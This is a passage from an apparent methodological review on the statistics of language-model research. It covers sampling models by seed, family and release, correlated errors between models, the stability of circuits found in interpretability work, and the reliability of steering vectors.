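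Format affects comparisons most when the models' average scores are close. On one of the datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat its 7B version by 3 points on average but lost to it in 7 of the 48 formats. GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano by 10 points on average and won in all 48.

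## Models as a sample, and the population they might represent

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, Haase and colleagues 12, and Rosenthal and colleagues seven. None of them could have drawn a random sample of "language models", because nobody has settled what belongs on the list. A claim about models in general could refer to at least five populations:

| Population | What varies | Are the units exchangeable? | Units available |
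|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds of one training recipe | Initial parameters and order of the data | Yes, by construction | 10 to 25 for a few small research models, usually one for a commercial model |
| Checkpoints of one training run | Amount of training | No, each grows out of the one before | Often over 100, all from one run |
| Sizes in one family | Number of parameters, often the training data too | Only after adjusting for size | Usually fewer than ten |
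| All released models | Everything | Doubtful, because many are close relatives | Thousands |
| Future models | Everything, including methods nobody has invented yet | No | None |

### Other seeds, checkpoints and sizes

A *random seed* is the number that initializes a random number generator. Since seeds are arbitrary, model instances that differ only in their seeds are as close to a textbook random sample as AI research gets. But the population they represent is only the models that the same training recipe could produce, so agreement among them is no evidence about a different recipe.

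Seeds can affect a model's average score a little and some of its specific behaviours a lot. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, cite a 2017 study by Reimers and Gurevych in which a lucky seed raised the scores of two leading language-processing systems by about 1%, enough to make a mediocre system look like the leader. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's early language model BERT 100 times with different seeds. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on test sentences that swapped subject and object. The same year, D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem *underspecification*, meaning that several behaviours are compatible with the training data and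 the usual test, and the seed can determine which one a model learns.

Researchers have since trained sets of models to study this. MultiBERTs (2021) contains 25 BERT models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. PolyPythias (2025) covers models that generate text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and its developers found mostly consistent training with a few outlier runs. All of these models are far smaller than today's commercial ones. (Whether the internal mechanisms also match across seeds is a separate question.)

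The seed can matter about as much as the choice of model. Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2025), in *Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models*, analysed 5,154 fine-tuning runs of four models (plain BERT and three biomedical versions) on 13 datasets. Their equation had random intercepts for models, datasets and model–dataset pairs, and let the effects of the seed and other training settings vary by pair. They attribute 4.4% of the variance in scores to the model and 17.2% to one seed, number 47.

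That comparison exaggerates the role of the seed. The 17.2% is the difference between runs with seed 47 and runs with seed 59, the reference. A rough conversion gives a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between the three seeds tested, compared with 3.1 points between models. That is still large for a factor that most papers don't report.

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues also found that the best model, BioLinkBERT, leads the next one by only 0.33 points, compared with 2.23 on the public leaderboard. But their standard error for the training method that separates the two models is 1.38 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to 3.0 and includes the leaderboard's figure. Four models and three seeds are therefore too few to establish that the lead is smaller than the leaderboard reports.

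Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are a much worse sample of models than seeds are. PolyPythias includes about 7,000 new checkpoints from 45 new training runs. They are useful for studying when a behaviour appears, but the 150 or so checkpoints from one run count as one model when the claim is about models.

Models of different sizes in one family differ in a known way, so an analyst has to adjust for size before treating them as exchangeable. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes this adjustment using two versions of a public leaderboard, one with 168 models from 75 families and the other with 216 from 146. In its equation, a model's abilities depend on its size, its amount of training data and a random effect for its family. The effect of size was more than four times as large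 for common-sense reasoning as for following instructions.

They then predicted the scores of six models they had left out, and nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score. But the data included smaller versions of all six, so the result supports predicting scores for a new size in a known family, which is much easier than predicting them for a new family.

### All released models

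This is probably what most people mean by "language models", and it includes thousands of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single leaderboard with more than 2,000.

A team could draw a random sample from such a leaderboard, but it would first have to decide how much each model should count. If every upload counts equally, most of the weight may go to small variants that hardly anyone uses. If every conversation counts equally, most of the weight goes to a few commercial models, and the team can test all of them. An effect could be common in the first population and absent from the second. A claim that most language models show an effect therefore needs to specify the weights, even if the sampling is perfect.

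### The case for treating models as fixed

Messing argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that researchers usually choose their models deliberately. This applies both to judges and to the systems under test. A hospital choosing between three models needs to know how those three perform, and the variation among all the models it could have considered is irrelevant.

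*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) follows this approach, treating participants and questions as random and models as fixed, and then comparing the models in pairs. By the same standard, BERT and its three biomedical versions should have been treated as fixed, because Sanchez Carmona and colleagues wanted to know which of them was best. The biomedical versions are also successive attempts to improve on BERT, so an analyst would not call the four models exchangeable before seeing the data.

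Having few models is another reason to treat them as fixed. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin suggests using at least 20 models for stable variance estimates. Lin considers every method for clustered data highly unreliable with fewer than five models, and recommends describing the tested models without generalizing beyond them. In the puzzle example, estimates of the standard deviation of slopes across models would range from about 3 to 9 points with 20 models, compared with 0 to 11 with five.

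Some teams try to include model slopes without success. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how language models translate words when the prompt conflicts with what they have learned, tried two equations that let the effects vary by model. Both gave *singular* fits, which means the software set a variance to zero or a correlation to exactly 1 or −1. The study therefore reports an equation with only a random intercept for models. This is understandable, but a singular fit doesn't show that the models respond alike. The paper's separate results for each model are a better guide to how much the effects differ.

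### The case for treating them as random

Most readers of a paper on reasoning want to learn about more than one particular model, such as phi-2. If the title or abstract makes a claim about language models in general, the tested models are a sample from a larger population, and the standard error should reflect how much the effect varies between models.

Wike and Church objected that words in experiments are not drawn at random, and the same objection applies to models. In both cases, a haphazard sample is a reason to claim less, but not a reason to leave out the variation. A psycholinguist who needs more words can usually find them, but a team that needs more unrelated language models may not be able to. Claiming less is then often the only option, and treating models as fixed is an honest way to do it. *AMEL*, for example, tested 12 models from five providers and found a consistent pattern,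 but declines to extrapolate to model families outside the study.

Treating models as random is most informative when the finding is how much models differ. *DEPART* gave each of seven models its own slope relating scores to the number of pieces the model's tokenizer splits a word into. On reasoning tasks, these slopes had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points per standard-deviation increase in the number of pieces. Differences in slope accounted for 12.1% of the variance in scores, almost as much as differences in the models' overall ability (12.7%). On knowledge and understanding tasks, differences in slope accounted for only 1.4%.

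The size of this variation is uncertain, though. Even with perfectly measured slopes, seven models would give a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 13 points for the standard deviation. The paper also warns that its statistical model pulls the seven slopes strongly towards their average. Six of the seven models come in pairs, with each pair from one developer.

### Twenty-two degrees of freedom from three models

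Benito-Santos and colleagues tested whether models perform better in English than in Spanish. They took English, Spanish and multilingual versions of the BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT architectures, nine models in all, and fine-tuned them to detect sexism in tweets. They used three tasks and scored each in two ways, measuring how much of the gap between a simple baseline and a perfect score each model closed.

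The three multilingual models closed 20.2% of the gap in English and 17.0% in Spanish, a significant difference of 3.2 points (p = .011). For the six monolingual models, the difference was 0.4 points (p = .85). The researchers concluded that language matters for multilingual models but has a negligible effect for monolingual ones.

The analysis of the multilingual models includes only three models but has 22 degrees of freedom, because its equation has random intercepts but no random slopes for language. The equation uses the same gap between English and Spanish for every model, so all 36 scores help to estimate the uncertainty of that gap. For a claim about multilingual models in general, the three models' separate gaps are the relevant data, and they provide two degrees of freedom.

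The paper includes such a test, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives p = .045. The corresponding 95% interval is 0.2 to 6.1 points. The effect remains narrowly significant because the three models happened to have similar gaps.

The evidence no longer supports the contrast with monolingual models. Each monolingual model works in only one language, so their language gap compares three English models with three Spanish ones, and the random intercepts affect it directly. The 95% interval for this gap runs from about −5.2 to 6.0 points, which easily includes the multilingual models' 3.2-point gap. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

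The English and Spanish tweets are also different texts, not translations, so one set may be harder than the other, much as one list of nouns may be easier than one list of verbs. The baseline adjusts for this only to the extent that the same tweets are hard for both the models and a simple word-frequency classifier. Neither test accounts for the variation between tweets, and adding more models would not fix that.

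### Models have relatives

Even two degrees of freedom may be too many, because DistilBERT's developers used *distillation*, training it to imitate BERT's outputs. Models can also share a base network, training data or a developer's methods.

Linguists who compare languages have the same difficulty and call it Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages may share a feature because they descend from a common ancestor or because their speakers were in contact, so standard tests that assume independence don't apply. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are like languages with a common ancestor. Distillation is more like contact, because it can cross family lines. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model, so each of them belongs to two families.

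Kim and colleagues measured how alike models are by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choices would match 33% of the time. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. The study then estimated what makes a pair more similar:

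| Feature of the pair | Added agreement, 349 models | Added agreement, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Accurate models from different companies therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend. Some of this may come from wrong answer keys, since strong models that correctly answer a mislabelled question will all appear to make the same mistake. The general pattern is also more convincing than the precise estimates. The published standard errors, often 0.1 points, are too small if they treat all 60,726 pairs of the 349 models as independent, because each model appears in 348 pairs.

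Public information doesn't always reveal which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### Agreement is not always kinship

Other measures make models look more closely related than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests shared training data as one cause. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which by itself raises the correlation. For example, two forecasters who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

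*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculated that five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The calculation used the models' yes-or-no votes, not their errors, so agreement on correct answers also counted as dependence, and five perfect models would count as one.

In the crossed model, the item terms capture anything that makes an item hard for every model, so correlated errors alone do not invalidate a sample of models. The problem arises if some models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that about 15 small models tended to err in the same direction on the same estimation questions, but models from one family were not detectably more alike than others. Ali (2026), in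 *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill did not explain. Most of the structure came from one small model's preference for certain answer letters, and the little that remained was linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

Near-duplicates are therefore a clear problem, while a shared brand name may or may not be.

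### What grouping by family repairs

Suppose the puzzle team tests 12 models, four from each of three families. As before, the effect of the extra sentence has a standard deviation of 6 points across models, or a variance of 36. Suppose half of this variance lies between families and half within them. The model term in the variance of the average drop is then

18/3 + 18/12 = 7.5,

which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. With 12 unrelated models, the term would be 36/12 = 3 and the standard error 1.7 points. The 12 models are worth about 36/7.5, or 4.8, unrelated ones. Adding more models from the same three families can never make them worth more than six. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of judges whose errors are correlated.

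In lme4, the team can replace `(1 + x | model)` with `(1 + x | family/model)`, which estimates the variation between and within families. This corrects the standard error, but three families provide only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval based on the model term alone is about 12 points either way. For 12 unrelated models, it would be about 4. If the budget allows 12 models, the team should choose one from each of 12 families.

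Grouping models by family works only if the family labels are right. Cai and colleagues put a base model and its instruction-tuned version in separate families because the effects of tuning are hard to predict. Their equation therefore treats the two as independent, even though the tuned version is trained from the base model. A single family label also can't represent a model derived from two others, or one with an undisclosed connection to another model.

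Grouping also cannot remove the effect of what all current models have in common. If they all learned a habit from the same web pages, that habit shifts every family's result equally, so it creates no variation between families. This is not a problem for a claim about current models, because the habit is part of what the team wants to measure.

### A hundred sessions, one model

Running one model many times does not make up for a shortage of models, because the runs differ only through random sampling from the same network. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), which compares how people and language models judge "if … then" statements, uses "respondent" for either a human participant or one sampling run of a model, so 100 runs look like 100 people in the data file. The study fits a separate equation for each language model, which keeps the conclusions about each one apart, but the variation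 between runs of one model is still not the same kind of variation as the differences between people.

Lin calls the mistake of treating such responses as independent participants *pseudoreplication*. The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is about how consistently one model answers, the unit is the session, which Lin's template treats as a random effect. A comparison of several models should use the model as the unit, so 20 runs of one model should contribute a single average.

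The variance formula gives the same answer. With one model, the term for model slopes is 36/1, so the standard error for a claim about models in general is at least 6 points, however many sessions the team runs. The team can't estimate this figure from one model. Running the same model at a different temperature doesn't help either.

Sessions are not always independent samples of one model's behaviour. Ali detected no link between a model's errors on different questions when the model sampled each answer independently, but links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A team that wants independent runs should therefore change the sampling seed for each question as well as for each session.

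### Models that do not exist yet

Readers usually want a claim to hold for the models they will use next. Treating models as random is necessary to support such a claim but not sufficient, because the variance between current models only shows how much another model of the current kind might differ. Next year's models are not in that population, and no sampling method could have included them.

Exchangeability also fails here for known reasons. Developers read about their models' failures and train against them, so publishing a weakness may make it less likely to appear in the next generation. Developers also change their methods and data, so a behavior that all current models share may disappear from all of them at once, and this can't be predicted from the variation between current models. Results can become outdated quickly. For example, newer models have already saturated the school maths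 benchmark.

The same product name can refer to different models over time. Lin cites a study in which Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions.

Researchers can still make predictions about future models, but they have to base them on something other than sampling. They can extend a trend across sizes or release dates, assuming it will continue. A known cause, such as the tokenizer problem with bracketed option letters, is a better basis because researchers can check for it in a new model before they run any tests. When researchers have neither a trend nor a cause, Lin advises having independent teams repeat the same test on later versions and other model families.

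## How far a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it

A tokenizer is an easy cause to check, but most causes of a model's behaviour lie deeper in the network. Interpretability researchers look there for a *circuit*, a small part of the network's internal connections that produces a given behaviour. They usually find circuits by averaging over a sample of prompts, and a different sample may give a different circuit. Yet papers often refer to "the" circuit for a task, as if it were a fixed feature of the model like its number of layers.

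### From two prompts to a circuit

The standard example is *indirect object identification*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in a study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a typical prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right. The search for a circuit goes like this:

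1. The researcher pairs this *clean* prompt with a *corrupted* one that lacks the clue, for example by changing the second "John" to "Anna". Now nothing in the prompt favours Mary over John.
2. The researcher runs both prompts and records the signals inside the network. These travel between attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, which process each word's position separately. A connection between two such components is an *edge*.
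3. The researcher runs the clean prompt again, but gives one edge the signal it carried on the corrupted prompt. If the model's score for "Mary" was 3.0 points above its score for "John" and is now only 2.4 above, the edge has an effect of 0.6 on this prompt.
4. The researcher repeats this for many prompts and averages the effects of each edge.
5. The edges with the largest averages form the circuit. To test it, the researcher gives all other edges their corrupted signals and checks whether the model still behaves as before.

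Step 3 is slow, because even a small model can have more than 10,000 edges. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each signal by the rate at which the output changes with that signal. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages that rate over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that step 4 estimates a population average from a sample. If s(e, x) is the effect of edge e on prompt x, the quantity of interest and its estimate are

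S(e) = E[s(e, x)] and Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e, xᵢ),

where E is the average over all the prompts that the task could include, and x₁ to xₙ are the prompts in the sample. In the terms of the crossed model, each prompt has its own random slope.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, they measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found a standard deviation of about half the mean. If that is the spread across single prompts, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean, so edges with very large effects would enter the circuit with almost any sample. But a circuit keeps only the edges above a cut-off, and edges with nearly equal scores close to the cut-off can easily swap places.

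### The same search, repeated

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the indirect-object task, subject–verb agreement (choosing a verb form to follow "The worker" or "The workers"), and a greater-than task (completing a range of years with a later year). They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap resamples from the original dataset, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts.

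They compared circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 16, the index is 16/24, or 0.67. They also measured how often each circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
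| Bootstrap resamples | 0.56 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.80 means about 89%.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every paper on a circuit report its average overlap under bootstrap resampling, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. That threshold is a convention. Under bootstrap resampling, only one of their eight combinations of model and task reaches it. That one, GPT-2 small on agreement, scores 1.00, but its circuit has only one edge. With fresh datasets, four of the eight reach the threshold. So whether a circuit counts as stable can depend on how the researcher varies the prompts.

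### Why does the bootstrap give the lowest overlap?

This result is odd because bootstrap resamples reuse the same prompts, so the circuits found on them should be at least as similar to each other as circuits found on entirely new prompts.

If a single prompt's effect has variance σ², the average over a resample of n prompts differs from the original average with a variance of about σ²/n. Two resamples therefore differ from each other with a variance of about 2σ²/n, the same as two fresh samples of n prompts. Resamples also share whatever was unusual about the original prompts, so the circuits found from them tend to include the same edges. Resampling noise alone can't explain a much lower overlap between resamples than between fresh samples.

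The mix of tasks cannot explain the gap either. The paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. But the gap is wider on the five combinations that all three methods cover, where the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases.

A better explanation is that the datasets differ. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, the study had both an existing dataset and a program that generates new prompts. On the indirect-object task, the base Llama model's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts when they were found on bootstrap resamples of the existing dataset, but on only 15% when they were found on newly generated prompts. The circuit found on the existing dataset without resampling already disagreed on 65%, so the dataset or the settings used with it produced the poor circuits,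 and resampling reproduced them. If the existing datasets were also smaller than the generated ones, their scores would be noisier, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

The 0.56 is therefore a poor estimate of how much a circuit would change if another team wrote its own prompts of the same kind. The 0.79 for fresh data is a more direct estimate. The index also doesn't measure whether a circuit works, because a search can find the same wrong circuit every time. Most of the Llama circuits for agreement disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of prompts whichever way the prompts varied, yet their overlap with fresh data was close to 0.8.

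Conversely, circuits with very different edges can perform almost equally well. Méloux and colleagues tried seven search settings on the greater-than task with the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.00.

### Templates that activate different circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. A circuit may change with new prompts of the same form, it may change when the prompts are rephrased, and a single circuit may fit some prompts much better than others.

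They reduce the first kind with a new scoring method, CEAP. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 2 and then from 2 to 10 as the input changes from corrupted to clean. Each unit of the first rise adds 4 points to the output, and each unit of the second adds 1. The signal's true contribution is 2 × 4 + 8 × 1 = 16. EAP-IG multiplies the whole rise, 10, by the average of the two rates, 2.5, and gets 25. CEAP multiplies each rise by its own rate, adds the results, and gets 16.

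Wu and colleagues prove that when the parts of a network combine additively, CEAP always ranks them by their true effect, while EAP-IG may not. This proof concerns accuracy rather than stability, since an inaccurate score can still be stable. They tested stability experimentally by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and finding circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits from CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG did.

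They consider the third kind of variation mostly harmless. They measure a circuit's failure as |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|, where the effect is the change in the output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, the failure score is 0.1. If the model's effect is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.021, the score is 20, although the gap between the two effects is only 0.02, compared with 0.05 in the first case. On one agreement prompt, the score was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as they added edges. Such extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero.

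Rephrasing a prompt is a serious problem because it can change almost every edge in the circuit. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts with various templates and found a circuit separately for each one in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object task and in Pythia-160M.

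One study tested whether a model with fewer connections would have to use the same circuit across prompt templates. The models it tested had most of their parameters forced to zero during training. Circuits found with different templates did overlap more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few parts for different computations.

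Their conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task has an unlimited number of possible templates, goes further than the evidence. The 30 templates in their agreement dataset produced two groups, not 30 unrelated circuits. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, likewise found that circuits for single indirect-object prompts cluster into families. Their prompts include both orders of the names, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) labels ABBA ("Mary and John … John … Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). If new templates mostly fall into known families, a short list of circuits could cover most of a task. Researchers can study whether this holds across a population of templates by sampling more of them.

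Wu and colleagues also cite the earlier study by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, but in that study the average overlap under paraphrase was 0.80. The two results may be compatible, because if every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the average over the mixture can be stable even though it doesn't describe the circuit for any one template.

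Differences between templates also affect the standard error. Suppose a researcher tests an edge on 10 templates with 100 prompts each. Its average effect is 10, with a standard deviation of 4 between templates and 5 between prompts with the same template. For a claim about new templates, the standard error is √(16/10 + 25/1000), or about 1.3. An ordinary bootstrap of the 1,000 prompts would give about 0.2. To support a claim about the task, the researcher has to resample whole templates, as with the puzzles written from 40 templates, and preferably use more of them.

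### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they made three independent datasets and searched for circuits in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes those that make little difference to the output.

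In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average, but two circuits from the *same* band overlapped by only 0.39. Nearly all of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore came from repeating the search with new data. Across the five models, the gap between these two overlap figures was 0.01 to 0.03.

They then tested what the edges do by starting from the edges that all five conditions shared and adding those found in only one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. In all five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

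The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They took the model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The explanation is redundancy. If either of two routes can carry a signal, removing one does little harm, so the search may discard one and keep the other. Small differences in the data then determine which one it keeps. In a ranking of all edges by EAP-IG, the edges unique to one band were mostly close to the cut-off or beyond it, which fits this account.

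Describing the circuits found with rare and common words as "one mechanism" still slightly oversimplifies. In the largest model, circuits from rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That may well be right, but the circuits as extracted are still not fully interchangeable.

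### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped words within one template, while Wu and colleagues compared templates. Their results on agreement suggest that both studies are right. When Bayat Makou's team varied the nouns in a fixed sentence form, circuit overlap in Pythia-160M was 0.69 between bands and 0.71 within them, and the circuits transferred well. Wu's team changed the sentence form and found different circuits in the same model.

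Prompts that test subject–verb agreement can also require different steps depending on the form of the sentence. In "The workers", the noun that determines the verb is the last word. In "The worker from the cities", it comes earlier, and a competing noun, "cities", follows it. A model can handle the first case without moving information between words, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found a single-edge circuit for such prompts in GPT-2 small.

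Low overlap between two circuits can't alone settle whether they do the same computation. Researchers need to compare it with the overlap between repeated searches on prompts of the same form. Wu and colleagues' result passes this check because circuits within each group of templates were similar, but the band differences in the copying task mostly fail it.

They also need to run each circuit on the other condition's prompts. If both circuits perform the same computation, each should work on both. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that this test can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt, or recall a memorised one. Six of the models demonstrably used different components for the two rules. The results for the three comparisons are:

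| What differs between the prompts | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Does the circuit transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, copying task | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | Mostly |
| Template, agreement in GPT-2 small | Substantial within a group | Almost zero between groups | One reported failure |
| Rule, purpose-built models | 0.79 | 0.21 | No |

In the failure in the middle row, Wu and colleagues used one prompt's circuit to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This one case shows that transfer can fail, but not how often. The most useful missing experiment would run every template's circuit on every other template. Until someone runs it, the near-zero overlap is good evidence that the model uses different components for different templates, but weaker evidence that it uses different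 algorithms.

Such a test has to be strict about which edges it keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. In the copying task, this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect and seem to transfer everywhere.

Even when a circuit transfers successfully, the model may have one mechanism that the search recovers in different forms, or several independent mechanisms that can each perform the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both possibilities. To tell which is true, researchers would have to disable the circuits one at a time and then together.

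A circuit can use the same components on different prompts without performing the same computation. Franco and colleagues found that one attention head in the indirect-object circuit kept its general role of moving the right name to the output, but carried different internal signals for different prompt templates.

### Steering vectors work on some inputs and backfire on others

Researchers also average over prompts to build a *steering vector*. They typically pair examples that show a behaviour with examples that don't, take the difference in the model's internal signals within each pair, and average the differences. Adding this average to the model's signals on a new prompt should make the behaviour more likely.

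*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built steering vectors from several types of prompt, using 250 training examples and 500 test examples for each combination of prompt type and behaviour. Every prompt type gave vectors that worked on average, but 29% to 43% of the test examples, depending on the prompt type, moved in the direction opposite to the one intended. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half did.

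These percentages imply very large item slopes. If the effects were normally distributed, 29% below zero would mean a standard deviation of 1.8 times the average effect, and 43% would mean 5.7 times. The study measured the effect directly from the model's scores for the possible answers, so none of this variation is run-to-run noise. With 500 examples, a researcher can be confident that the average effect is positive but still have little idea how the vector will affect the next prompt.

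Building the vector from different prompts seems to help little. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. Their directions could differ substantially, but the sizes of their effects were highly correlated. The copying circuits also differed between prompts while giving similar results. The thesis interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of one underlying representation of the behaviour.

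The behaviour itself matters more, and researchers can partly predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. In the 2025 study, steering vectors had larger and more consistent effects when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can calculate that similarity before steering.

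## Whether a mechanism found in one model exists in others

Even a circuit that is consistent across prompts comes from a single network, often GPT-2 small. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which other models have the same circuit and what would justify saying so. According to *Position* (2026), a paper urging more research on training, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically can't say whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium or in GPT-2 small trained from a different random seed.

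Finding a circuit in one model is weak evidence even about other models trained with the same recipe. If only 5% of random seeds produced the circuit, a team studying one model would still find it one time in 20. Finding it once therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of seeds produce it. Finding it in five models out of five raises that lower bound to 55%, and nine out of nine raises it to 72%. These figures assume that the team can tell whether a second model has the circuit, which is often the harder problem.

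### What would make two circuits the same?

Researchers usually identify an attention head by its layer and number, such as "layer 3, head 1". The number is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. There is little reason to expect head 1 to do the same job in a model trained from another seed, so a list of heads from one model can't be checked directly against another model.

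Neurophysiologists have a similar problem when they compare cell types in animals whose brains are wired differently. Trott borrows their approach and proposes five ways in which two mechanisms may correspond. An example of such a mechanism is the *induction head*, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to produce it.

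| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Found in models of many sizes |
| Position | They are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Timing | They appear at a similar point in training | Similar trajectories |
| Relation | They connect to other parts in the same way | Each relies on a head that attends to the previous token |
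| Configuration | They occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations | Trott cites no evidence |

Trott considers the objection that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same. Trott replies that function is probably the only strictly necessary correspondence, but that other correspondences add confidence. Differences between models are also informative, for example if small models acquire the same function later than large ones.

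Comparing mechanisms by function also requires a precise test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a test in which researchers write the proposed algorithm as a program and compile it into a small transformer. Two networks share this interpretation if the compiled transformer is a *causal abstraction* of both. Roughly, this means that changing a step of the program has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of either network. The networks can differ in size and use different heads. The test requires a specific algorithm, and a vague program will match more networks than a detailed one.

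### When a head appears, and where

Trott applied the framework to a simple component, a head that attends from each token to the one just before it. The study used 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and 16 checkpoints of each model. Trott ran each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words, calculated how much of each head's attention went to the previous token, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

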